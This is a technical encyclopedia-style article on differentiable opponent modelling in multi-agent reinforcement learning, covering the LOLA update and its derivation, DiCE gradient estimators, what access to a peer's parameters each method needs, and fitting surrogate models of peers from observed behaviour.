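# Differentiable opponent modelling and its need for access to other agents' parameters

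## Repeated games, learning agents and what one agent can know of another

Differentiable opponent modelling is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A learning agent fits a differentiable model of another agent's behaviour, then uses the model's derivatives to work out how changing its own behaviour would change the other agent's. Researchers mostly apply the technique where the agents' goals partly conflict and partly coincide. They call the other agent an "opponent" even where their goals coincide. In this section, "peer" means any other agent in the same environment.

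The calculation is simplest when the learner can read the peer's parameters directly. If someone else owns the peer, they will rarely share its parameters, so the learner has to use a model fitted to the peer's observed behaviour instead. How much this loses depends on what the learner needed the parameters for.

### Policies, returns and gradients

An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed. The numbers that determine the policy are its parameters, written θ. They may be a few probabilities in a table or the weights of a large neural network. How the numbers encode a policy is called its parameterisation, and different numbers can encode the same behaviour. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the LOLA method, gives the example of a network whose weights can be permuted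 within a layer without changing the agent's behaviour.

After each action the agent receives a reward. Its return over an episode is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.96, which Foerster and colleagues used for both games described below, a reward 25 rounds away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Agent 1's expected return depends on both agents' parameters, so it is written V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

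Gradient ascent is the standard way to improve a policy. The gradient of V₁ with respect to θ₁ lists, for each of agent 1's parameters, how fast the expected return would rise if that parameter went up slightly. The agent moves all its parameters a small step in that direction and repeats. A naive learner does exactly this and treats all other agents as fixed:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Here δ is the step size and ∇₁ means the gradient with respect to θ₁ alone.

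Backpropagation is the usual way to compute the gradient of a quantity produced by a long chain of operations. It works back from the result to the inputs, multiplying the derivatives of the steps along the way, so it needs a known formula for every step. If one step is something the agent can observe but has no formula for, such as another agent's decision, backpropagation cannot get past that step.

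Policy-gradient methods get around the gap by sampling. The agent plays many episodes and makes actions that were followed by high returns more likely. The gradient of the expected return equals the average, over episodes, of the return multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's own actions, so only the agent's own policy needs to be differentiable. Estimates from sampled episodes are noisy because each return also depends on chance and on everything the peer did, so Foerster and colleagues averaged over batches of 4,000 episodes.

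### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the work on this subject tests its methods on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), a repeated game in which two players choose in each round to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in the LOLA paper, with the row player's first:

| | Peer cooperates | Peer defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Learner defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

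In each round, defecting gets the learner one point more than cooperating would, whatever the peer does. But if both players always defect, each gets −2 a round, compared with −1 if both always cooperate.

Repetition matters because a player can base its next move on the last round. A memory-one policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round (both cooperated, only the learner did, only the peer did, or neither did). Always defecting sets all five to 0. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, sets the opening probability and the two that follow a cooperating peer to 1, and the two that follow a defecting peer to 0. Because the two players have only ten probabilities between them, one can write each player's expected return as an exact formula and differentiate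 it without sampling games.

A selfish player does best by cooperating throughout against tit-for-tat, and by defecting against a player who always defects. Mutual tit-for-tat and mutual defection are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing policy alone, and the game has infinitely many others. Equilibrium theory does not determine which of them a pair of learners will reach.

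In practice, two naive learners nearly always end up in mutual defection. Foerster and colleagues found that such pairs averaged −1.98 a round at the end of training, over 50 runs, with either exact or sampled gradients. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with equivalent payoffs and recorded the final policies. On average, the agents cooperated 2% of the time in the first round, 19% of the time after mutual cooperation, and practically never after mutual defection. Naive learning could reach tit-for-tat from policies close enough to it, but never did from nearly random ones.

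Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a short argument that explains the result. Take a peer that responds only to the learner's last move, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Suppose that cooperating costs a player c and brings the other player b. (LOLA's payoffs take this form, with b = 2 and c = 1, once one adds 2 to every entry, which changes no player's incentives.) If the learner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the peer will cooperate in a fraction q + (p − q)x of them, and the learner's average payoff is

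bq + (b(p − q) − c)x

An agent gains by cooperating more only if p − q, the peer's degree of reciprocity, exceeds c/b, which is one half for LOLA's payoffs. Discounting raises this threshold slightly, to about 0.52 at γ = 0.96, because the peer responds a round later.

Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1, well above the threshold. A peer with a nearly random policy has a reciprocity near 0. Even if p and q are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, reciprocity exceeds one half only one time in eight. Two freshly started learners thus each face a peer against whom cooperation loses points, so each cooperates less. Once p and q are both close to 0, reciprocity is close to 0 too, and neither learner's gradient points back towards cooperation.

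Policies with many more than five numbers can reach the same outcome. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model to play the game, each for its own return, and the pair also settled on mutual defection. Large populations can avoid this outcome if their members learn at different rates. In simulations of 2,500 gradient learners, Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population with a single shared learning rate ended in universal defection, while one with widely varying rates ended in a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for others to profit from responding to it. Two learners on their own don't have a group of slow learners to sustain reciprocity in this way.

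### The Coin Game

In the IPD, defection is a single labelled move. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed the Coin Game to have no such move, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a 5×5 grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The best joint policy is for each player to collect only its own colour, but each is always tempted to take both.

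If both players grab every coin they can, their gains and losses cancel and each can expect a total of zero. Agents trained for their own score learned to pick up coins of every colour, and a pair of them averaged 2 points each in test games, against 68 for a pair trained to maximise the joint score. Reciprocating is also harder than in the IPD, because a player has to remember who took what and carry out its reward or punishment over a series of moves. Agents therefore generally use recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and no exact formula for the return is available.

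Later versions of the game differ in ways that affect scores, so scores from different papers are a poor basis for comparing methods. In the LOLA paper, a new coin of random colour and position appears after a player takes the last one. Zhao and colleagues used a 3×3 grid with one coin that changes colour each time, so full cooperation earns each player a third of a point per step. They also report that the original LOLA code always gave the coin to the red agent when both agents arrived together, and that bugs like this make the original results impossible to reproduce.

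### Two effects that a fixed peer leaves out

A learner's actions can change a peer's behaviour in two ways. The peer may react, because its policy takes the learner's past actions as input. It may also learn, which changes the policy itself.

"Treating the peer as fixed" can mean ignoring one of these effects or both. An agent that takes the peer's *actions* as given ignores both. An agent that takes the peer's *policy* as given still accounts for the peer's reaction to being treated well, which is the term b(p − q) in the argument above. A naive learner with exact gradients does this. A naive learner that works from sampled returns has more difficulty, because the reaction is only a weak signal in noisy totals.

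Other agents' reactions can be hard to trace even if none of them is learning. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a donor gives up some of its own payoff to help a recipient, the recipient rates the donor, and future partners read the rating before deciding how generous to be. Any benefit to the donor comes from a third party's decision several meetings later. Where the best policy depended on reputations, standard algorithms that learn from sampled returns ended up responding the same way whatever the partner's reputation.

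A naive learner ignores how its policy affects what its peer learns. Suppose the learner switches from always defecting to tit-for-tat. Its own reciprocity rises from 0 to 1, and a naive peer that had been learning to defect now has a gradient that points towards cooperation. This could be worth nearly a point a round to the learner in the long run, but its own gradient doesn't account for this, because the learner treats θ₂ as fixed when it evaluates V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The peer's next parameters will be θ₂ + Δθ₂, and the step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the environment as non-stationary from each agent's point of view, with the agent's own actions influencing how it changes. Choosing a policy partly for its effect on what a peer will learn is called opponent shaping, and LOLA does it by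 differentiating through Δθ₂.

Each correction requires a derivative of something inside the peer. Correcting for the peer's reactions requires the learner to know how the peer's action probabilities depend on what the peer observes, and correcting for the peer's learning requires it to know how the peer's parameters will change in response to the learner's policy.

### Kinds of access

Papers differ a good deal in what they let the learner know, and "access to the opponent" can mean several kinds of knowledge that are easily confused.

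1. The peer's parameters: the actual weights, with the architecture they belong to. The learner can compute any derivative of the peer's policy, including derivatives with respect to the weights themselves.
2. The peer's policy as a function that the learner can query anywhere. The learner can ask what the peer would do in any situation, including situations that never arise in play, but does not see the numbers that produce the answer. In the memory-one IPD five queries reveal the whole policy. For a recurrent network no practical number of them will.
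3. The peer's reward function. Without it the learner cannot say which changes the peer would count as improvements, and so cannot predict the direction of its learning.
4. The peer's learning rule and learning rate, which determine how experience becomes a change of policy and how large the change is.
5. A simulator of the environment, in which the learner can play out as many imaginary episodes as it likes.
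6. Observed actions only: the record of what the peer did in the episodes that really took place. Even this usually includes an assumption, namely that the learner can also see the situation to which the peer was responding.

When one designer trains all the agents, as in most published experiments, everything on the list is readily available. It is much harder to get when the agents are independently owned. Meulemans and colleagues note that centralised training is impossible where agents must be developed separately. Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that access to other agents' parameters during training is justifiable only in fully cooperative settings, because the strategies of agents with their own objectives are inherently private. That seems right as a default but slightly too strong as a rule, since an owner might publish an agent's weights, or show them to a counterpart to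 make a promise credible. If the agent keeps learning, though, one disclosure would not be enough, because its weights change with every update.

Free querying is plausible only if the owner lets outsiders run the agent on inputs of their choosing, and an owner with something to lose has reason to refuse. In a game with public rules, an outsider can often write down the peer's reward function, as in the Coin Game, where the two players' rewards mirror each other. It is harder to find out what a company has trained its bargaining agent to maximise. An outsider will normally have to guess the peer's learning rule and learning rate. A simulator is easy to get for a board game and hard to get for a market, largely regardless of who owns the peer. Any agent that meets the peer will observe at least some of its actions.

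It also matters when a method uses its access. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that need information about the peer at every policy update from its own method, which needs it only in a preparatory phase, against practice partners that the designers built. Full knowledge of these partners is unobjectionable, but whether the resulting agent copes with a stranger depends on how closely the stranger resembles them.

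Oracle access is the direct use of facts that behaviour does not reveal, such as a peer's parameters, reward function or learning rule. A learner without the peer's parameters can instead fit a surrogate, which is a differentiable model of the peer's policy, but this does not supply the peer's reward function or learning rule. When Foerster and colleagues replaced the peer's true parameters with an estimate from its observed actions, their update still used the peer's reward and assumed that the peer learns by gradient ascent at a given rate. Zhao and colleagues also tested agents that saw only each other's actions, but let them practise in a simulator with the true rules of the game.

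## The LOLA update when the other agent's parameters are known

A LOLA learner improves its policy against the policy its peer will have after the peer's next update. It does gradient ascent on V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂), so it needs a formula for the peer's step Δθ₂. It can write one down if it can read the peer's parameters and knows the peer's objective.

### Deriving the update

Foerster and colleagues assume that the peer is a naive learner, so its step is

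Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that the learner assumes its peer uses. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) notes that it may differ from the peer's actual rate. The step depends on θ₁ because the peer's return depends on what the learner does.

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the learner's new return by its old return plus the step multiplied by the slope:

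V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The vector ∇₂V₁ gives the rate at which the learner's return changes as each of the peer's parameters increases. The added product is positive when the peer's next update moves its parameters in a direction that increases the learner's return.

It remains to differentiate with respect to θ₁. Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule yields two corrections to the naive gradient:

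∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₁) ∇₂V₂ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁

The anticipation term, which contains ∇₁∇₂V₁, adjusts for the slightly different policy the learner will face after the peer's step, with that step held fixed. The shaping term, which contains ∇₁∇₂V₂, accounts for how the learner's parameters affect the step itself. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, and each entry gives the change in the peer's gradient for one of its parameters as one of the learner's parameters increases. Multiplying by ∇₂V₁ converts these changes into gains or losses for the learner.

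Foerster and colleagues drop the anticipation term, because their interest is in steering the peer, and leave its effect to future work. The LOLA update is then

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

Later papers mostly restore the anticipation term. Willi and colleagues distinguish "Taylor" LOLA from "exact" LOLA, which skips the Taylor expansion and differentiates V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, so the gradient includes both corrections. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) also uses a version that keeps the anticipation term and skips the expansion.

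### A favour, worked by hand

Suppose that agent 2 can do agent 1 a favour, which agent 1 can then return. A favour costs the giver 1 point and brings the receiver 3. Agent 2 offers one with probability y, and agent 1 returns it with probability x. Each policy is a single number, and the expected returns are

V₁ = 3y − xy

V₂ = 3xy − y

At the starting point x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, the naive gradient for x is −y = −0.5, because if y stays fixed, returning favours only loses points for agent 1. A naive agent 1 therefore lowers x.

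Agent 2's own gradient is 3x − 1 = −0.4, so its next update will reduce the favours it offers. The mixed derivative ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is 3, so each unit increase in x raises agent 2's gradient by 3. Agent 1 gains 3 − x = 2.8 points per unit of y. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the shaping term is 0.1 × 3 × 2.8 = +0.84. Adding this to the naive gradient of −0.5 gives a LOLA gradient of +0.34, so agent 1 raises x, whereas a naive learner would lower it.

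One can check this without derivatives. If agent 1 raises x from 0.2 to 0.3, its return against the current y falls from 1.40 to 1.35. But agent 2's predicted step shrinks from −0.04 to −0.01, and after that step agent 1's return is 1.323, compared with 1.288 if x stays at 0.2. When the look-ahead rate is below about 0.06, the predicted effect on agent 2 is too small to make up for the immediate loss, and LOLA lowers x too.

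In the long run, the shaping here benefits only agent 1. If both agents are naive, the favours stop and both end with nothing. If agent 1 uses LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 and both agents take small enough steps, x settles at 1/3 and y at 0.8. At x = 1/3, agent 2 breaks even on each favour, so it still ends with nothing, while agent 1 earns about 2.13 by returning just enough favours to keep them coming. LOLA maximises only its user's own return, and whether the peer also gains depends on the game and on how the peer learns.

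### Policy prediction, which answers the peer's step without steering it

Seven years before LOLA, Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, also had a learner forecast the other agent's next step. Their learner computes its own gradient as if the other agent had already taken that step, but treats the step as fixed. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) calls this method LookAhead and shows that its update is the naive gradient plus the anticipation term, with no shaping term. The original LOLA update has the shaping term but not the anticipation term.

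In the favour game, the anticipation term is (−1) × (−0.04) = +0.04, so policy prediction gives x a gradient of −0.46. Agent 1 predicts that it will receive slightly fewer favours, so it expects to lose slightly less by returning some of them, but it still lowers x.

The two corrections are easy to confuse. Schäfer and Anandkumar identified a simplified form of another algorithm, competitive gradient descent, with LOLA. Willi and colleagues later proved that this simplified form is the same as LookAhead instead, and so does no shaping.

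There are two arguments for policy prediction. The first, from Letcher and colleagues, is that when agents update simultaneously, the peer computes its next step from the learner's current parameters and uses the new ones only in the following step. The learner's current update therefore cannot alter Δθ₂, and LOLA's formula makes sense only as a proxy for influence over later steps. The second is a convergence guarantee for two-player games with two actions each, where plain gradient ascent can leave the players' strategies cycling forever even though their average payoffs converge. Zhang and Lesser proved that the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if at least one player predicts the other's step over a short enough horizon. Too long a horizon can lead them to a point that is not an equilibrium.

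A guarantee of convergence to equilibrium is worth little in social dilemmas. Every Nash equilibrium of the favour game has y = 0, so convergence to equilibrium means that the favours stop. The resting point that LOLA reaches, with x at 1/3, is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 would gain by returning less if agent 2 kept its strategy fixed. Letcher and colleagues found the same difference in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where LookAhead agents mostly defected and LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat. However, LOLA's shaping term can also push agents away from equilibria that would have been good for both. Letcher and colleagues' method multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1, recalculated at every step, which restores local convergence to stable equilibria. Agents using it still played tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA agents.

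### Estimating the update from sampled episodes

Without exact formulas for V₁ and V₂, the learner has to estimate the derivatives from episodes. The policy-gradient method described earlier is also known as the score-function estimator, because the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken is called the score. For the mixed derivative, Foerster and colleagues apply it once for each agent:

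∇₁∇₂V₂ = E[ R₂ · ∇₁ log π₁ · (∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ ]

R₂ is the peer's return in an episode, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the actions each agent took in that episode. The estimate is correct on average because the agents choose their actions independently. To compute ∇₂ log π₂, the learner needs the peer's parameters as well as the action it took, because it has to know how changing each of the peer's weights would change the probability of that action.

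This estimator is noisy even in the favour game, where each agent makes only one decision. The score of an event with probability p is 1/p if the event happens and −1/(1 − p) if it does not. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, agent 2 offers a favour and agent 1 returns it one time in ten, which contributes 2 × 5 × 2 = 20. Agent 2 offers a favour and agent 1 does not return it four times in ten, which contributes (−1) × (−1.25) × 2 = 2.5. If agent 2 offers nothing, the contribution is 0. The average is the true value, 3, but two thirds of it comes from the rarest outcome, and a single sample has a standard deviation of about 5.8. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 370 samples.

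The estimate is much noisier in longer games. The estimator pairs each reward with every earlier action of both agents, so the reward in round 150 brings in 22,500 products of scores. Most of these products link the reward to actions that had no effect on it. They average to zero but add noise. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected return in that situation, removes some of this noise.

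Researchers prefer to compute such derivatives with automatic differentiation, software that applies the chain rule to a program step by step. They usually write a stand-in objective, the log-probability of the actions multiplied by the sampled return, whose first derivative is the policy-gradient estimate. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) shows that differentiating a second time gives wrong answers, because the objective treats the sampled return as a constant that doesn't depend on any agent's policy. In one of the paper's examples, the true second derivative is −4 and the stand-in objective gives −2. In LOLA, the peer's sampled step is η R₂ ∇₂ log π₂. If R₂ is treated as a constant, θ₁ doesn't appear in this expression, so the derivative with respect to θ₁ is zero and the shaping term of +0.84 disappears without any error message.

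DiCE repairs this by multiplying each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but has a non-zero derivative:

exp(τ − ⊥(τ))

Here τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions, by both agents, up to that reward. The stop-gradient operator ⊥ leaves the value of τ unchanged but makes the software treat it as a constant. The exponent is therefore 0 and the factor is 1. The factor's derivative is the factor multiplied by the gradient of τ, which is the score. The factor remains after each differentiation, so the software can differentiate any number of times. Differentiating once with respect to θ₂ and once with respect to θ₁ gives the product of two scores in the estimator above. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the result is correct on average for derivatives of any order. They also estimated the derivatives of the iterated prisoner's dilemma from 100,000 samples and compared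 them with the exact ones. The correlation was 0.999 for first derivatives and 0.97 for second derivatives.

Their version of LOLA, LOLA-DiCE, needs no Taylor expansion:

1. Copy the peer's parameters.
2. Play out a batch of episodes between the learner and the copy, and move the copy one step up the gradient of the peer's return.
3. Repeat this for as many look-ahead steps as desired.
4. Play out a new batch against the updated copy, and improve the learner's parameters by differentiating through everything that went before.

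With batches of 64 episodes of 150 rounds each, LOLA-DiCE pairs learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while the original sampled LOLA did not learn stably. The comparison rests on only five runs, but the original LOLA had used batches of 4,000 episodes, more than 60 times as many.

Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019), in *Loaded DiCE*, reduced the noise further. They rearranged the DiCE objective so that advantages, which are estimates of how much better an action was than the average action in the same situation, could replace sampled returns. They tested this on small random decision problems with known derivatives, using an exact value function to compute the advantages. Their estimates approached the true values with far smaller batches than DiCE needed. A learned value function is never exact, and its errors bias the estimates.

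They also introduced a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that discounts the influence of earlier actions on higher-order derivatives. At λ = 1 the estimator keeps every dependency, which made it too noisy in two simulated locomotion tasks. At λ = 0 it keeps only the dependencies between actions taken at the same time. That would be a poor choice for shaping in a repeated game, because reciprocity depends on each agent responding to what the other did in the previous round, and λ = 0 drops the dependencies between those actions.

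### What LOLA achieved with full access

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in two games small enough to compute gradients exactly, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and iterated matching pennies. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. Pairs of identical learners trained for 50 runs in each setting, and the LOLA agents had access to their peer's true parameters throughout.

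| Learners | Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma | Return per round (standard deviation) | Equilibrium play in matching pennies | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0.06 |

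LOLA pairs thus came close to full cooperation, which earns −1 a round. The returns are a better guide to cooperation than the tit-for-tat percentages, which evidently do not count cooperating pairs. If 20.8% of the naive pairs had ended in mutual tit-for-tat and the rest in mutual defection, their average return would have been about −1.79, well above the −1.98 they earned. Sampling made LOLA somewhat less reliable, as the larger spread of returns shows, but most of the gain remained.

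Zhao and colleagues confirmed the result in 20 runs at each of several payoff settings. They counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if it earned more than 80% of the best joint reward and both agents cooperated less than 65% of the time after the other had defected. LOLA met this test in every run of every version of the game that was a real dilemma, when policies had one probability per situation and hyperparameters were well tuned.

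Matching pennies is weaker evidence for shaping than it appears. In a zero-sum game V₂ = −V₁, and substituting this into the derivation makes the shaping and anticipation terms identical. To first order, LOLA's correction is then the same as that of policy prediction, which is not designed to influence the peer. The matching-pennies result therefore shows that accounting for the peer's next step helps, but showing that influencing that step helps requires a game with partly shared interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

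### What the learner has to know

Each part of the update draws on a different kind of knowledge.

| Part of the update | What the learner needs |
|---|---|
| ∇₁V₁, the naive gradient | Its own rewards, and the peer's policy if it computes the gradient exactly |
| ∇₂V₁, the value to the learner of changes in the peer | The peer's parameters and the architecture they belong to |
| ∇₁∇₂V₂, the learner's influence on the peer's gradient | The same parameters, and the peer's value function V₂, which depends on the peer's rewards and discount factor |
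| Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, the peer's step | The peer's learning rule and learning rate |
| Exact derivatives | The complete rules of the game |
| Sampled derivatives | Many episodes during which neither policy changes, with the peer's observations, actions and rewards on record |
| LOLA-DiCE's look-ahead steps | A simulator, because the updated copy of the peer exists nowhere else |

Willi and colleagues explicitly assume that the learner has the true model of its opponent, including its payoff function, parameters and gradients. Policy prediction requires only slightly less, since Zhang and Lesser's learner must know the other agent's current strategy and either its gradient or its payoffs. Zhang and Lesser judged such requirements unlikely to hold in practice and then designed an approximate variant that uses only the learner's own rewards.

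The peer's value function is easy to overlook in this list because people usually focus on the parameters. Suppose that agent 1 in the favour game knows y exactly but believes that a returned favour is worth 1 point to agent 2 instead of 3. The mixed derivative falls from 3 to 1, and the shaping term from 0.84 to 0.28. The LOLA gradient becomes −0.22, so agent 1 now lowers x even though it is right about how agent 2 behaves.

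The LOLA update also depends on how the peer parameterises its policy, so knowing the policy alone is not enough. So far agent 2 has stored y itself. Suppose it instead stores a number z and computes y = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), as most neural networks would. At y = 0.5, a small change in z moves y by a quarter as much. This factor of a quarter enters the shaping term twice, through ∇₂V₁ and through the mixed derivative, so the term shrinks sixteenfold to about 0.05. The LOLA gradient becomes −0.45, which reverses the direction of the update even though agent 2 behaves exactly as before and agent 1 uses the same look-ahead rate.

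This sensitivity affects what LOLA learns. Zhao and colleagues applied an invertible linear transformation to both agents' parameters in the prisoner's dilemma, which left every policy available, and LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat at all. When they replaced the probabilities with neural networks, LOLA failed in the versions of the game with smaller rewards for cooperation. The agents had each other's true parameters in all these runs, which made the LOLA gradient computable, but the gradient still depended on an arbitrary choice of encoding.

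### Where one designer trains every agent

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a designer's full access to its own agents to prepare them for unfamiliar partners. One way to find an agent's weaknesses is to train an adversary that minimises the agent's score. This works well in competitive games, but in a cooperative game the adversary sabotages the task, which teaches the agent nothing because no change in its own behaviour would help.

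Rational Policy Gradient allows an adversary to be difficult only in ways that would make sense with some partner. Each adversary trains only to maximise its own reward, in a separate copy of the game with a second agent called a manipulator. The manipulator pursues the hostile objective, but it cannot act on the victim directly, so it chooses behaviour that influences what the adversary learns. It computes this influence by differentiating through the adversary's updates, as in LOLA. The designer discards the manipulators after training.

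LOLA's assumptions hold by construction here, because the adversary is a gradient learner and the manipulator has its weights, rewards and learning rule. The designer can also set the look-ahead rate for convenience. In small matrix games, Lauffer and colleagues made it ten times the adversary's real learning rate so that the manipulator could project further ahead without extra look-ahead steps. They estimated the gradients with Loaded DiCE at λ = 0.95 or 0.99, which keeps most of the links between actions at different times.

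Rational Policy Gradient was tested in several games, including Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare meals together in a shared kitchen. An ordinary adversarial method for producing diverse cooks rewards them for working well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. In one small kitchen, the cooks it produced scored 240 with their own copies and 1.25 with each other, but only because they blocked the plate dispenser whenever they had a different partner. Cooks trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both pairings, which suggests that this kitchen offers little room for truly incompatible strategies. Rational Policy Gradient could also expose real weaknesses. A cook that scored 240 with its own copy scored 4.6 with an adversary that moved around the kitchen anticlockwise, which is a sensible way to move but one the cook had never encountered.

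Even with full access to the other agent's parameters, adding manipulators made training about three times slower than the ordinary method for diverse cooks. The higher-order gradients were still noisy enough to require large batches. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversaries always converge to rational strategies.

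## Fitting a differentiable model of another agent from its behaviour

A learner that cannot read a peer's parameters can still observe the peer's behaviour and fit a surrogate to it by ordinary supervised learning. Each observed decision pairs the situation the peer faced with the action it took, and the learner adjusts the surrogate's parameters φ until the surrogate produces similar actions in similar situations. The surrogate is usually a small neural network, so the learner can differentiate its output with respect to its inputs. Lin and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of the procedure, for their game in which donors help recipients and recipients rate donors.

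### What to record

In a two-player game, the learner can observe a peer only in their own interactions, but in a larger population it may also see how the peer treats others. Suppose 30 agents play the donation game, and each donates once to every other agent per episode. A peer then makes 29 donations, only one of them to the learner, so recording all public donations gives the learner 29 times as many examples of the peer's generosity. These examples are also more varied, because a peer decides how much to give based on the recipient's reputation, and in its own interactions the learner sees the peer respond only to the learner's reputation.

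Lin and colleagues define their loss over the learner's own meetings, but their full algorithm records every public donation and rating. Using all of these records is better if the peer treats everyone by the same rule. If the peer holds a grudge against the learner in particular, its behaviour towards others is a misleading guide to how it will treat the learner. The learner then needs to use only its own meetings or add an input that identifies the peer's partner.

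### Which inputs to give the model

The surrogate should receive every input the peer responds to. If one is missing, the surrogate averages over it, which can erase the effect the learner is looking for. Under Stern Judging, one of the rating rules Lin and colleagues use, a donor earns a good rating for helping a recipient in good standing or refusing one in bad standing, and a bad rating otherwise. If half of all recipients are in good standing, helping and refusing each earn a good rating half the time. A surrogate that receives only the donor's action will therefore predict 0.5 for both, and its derivative with respect to the action will be zero, even though the action completely determines the rating once the recipient's standing is known.

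At least one of the model's inputs must also be something the learner's behaviour affects, such as the learner's last move or reputation. Otherwise the peer's predicted response to the learner is always zero, however accurately the model predicts the peer's actions.

A model of a peer with a memory needs a history of past steps as input. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) paired a learner with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, each starting at a random point in its cycle. Learners with recurrent networks inferred the partners' positions in their cycles and did well, while learners that received only the current observation did worse. The experiment concerned policies, but a surrogate for such a partner would have the same difficulty if it received only the current observation. A longer history also means more parameters to fit from the same data.

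### The loss

For discrete actions, the standard choice is maximum likelihood. The learner minimises

L(φ) = −E[ log π̂_φ(a | o) ]

where o is what the peer observed, a is the action it took, π̂_φ(a | o) is the probability the surrogate gave to that action, and the average runs over the recorded pairs. If the surrogate is a table with one probability per situation, the minimum is simply the observed frequencies. Suppose that a peer in the iterated prisoner's dilemma cooperated in 45 of the 50 rounds after the learner cooperated and in 4 of the 20 rounds after it defected. The fitted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so the estimate of the peer's reciprocity is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 20 rounds after a defection.

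Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, add a term for the entropy H, which measures how evenly the surrogate spreads its probability over the actions:

L(φ) = −E[ log π̂_φ(a | o) + λH(π̂_φ) ]

The extra term discourages overconfident predictions. They set λ to 0.001, so its influence is slight.

For continuous actions, such as the size of a donation, Lin and colleagues use the squared error:

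L(φ) = E[ (π̂_φ(o) − a)² ]

Minimising squared error amounts to maximum likelihood if the peer's actions scatter around the prediction with Gaussian noise of constant size. The best fit predicts the peer's average action in each situation, which suits the deterministic peers in the donation game. For a peer that gives everything or nothing with equal probability, it would predict a half donation, which the peer never makes. A surrogate that outputs a distribution over actions, fitted by maximum likelihood, avoids this problem.

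### How much old data to keep when the peer is changing

If the peer is learning too, the older records describe a policy that it no longer has. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this policy drift and list it as one of the two main difficulties in inferring policies from history. (The other is that the peers are busy modelling the learner.)

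Including old data makes the estimate lag behind the peer's current behaviour, but discarding them makes it noisier. Suppose a peer's probability of cooperating in a situation is near one half and falls by 0.01 per episode, and the learner observes one such choice per episode. An average over the last w episodes overestimates the current probability by about 0.005w and has a standard error of about 0.5/√w. Increasing w from 5 to 50 reduces the standard error from 0.22 to 0.07 but raises the overestimate from 0.025 to 0.25. The root-mean-square error is smallest at about 17 episodes, or about 11 if the peer changes twice as fast.

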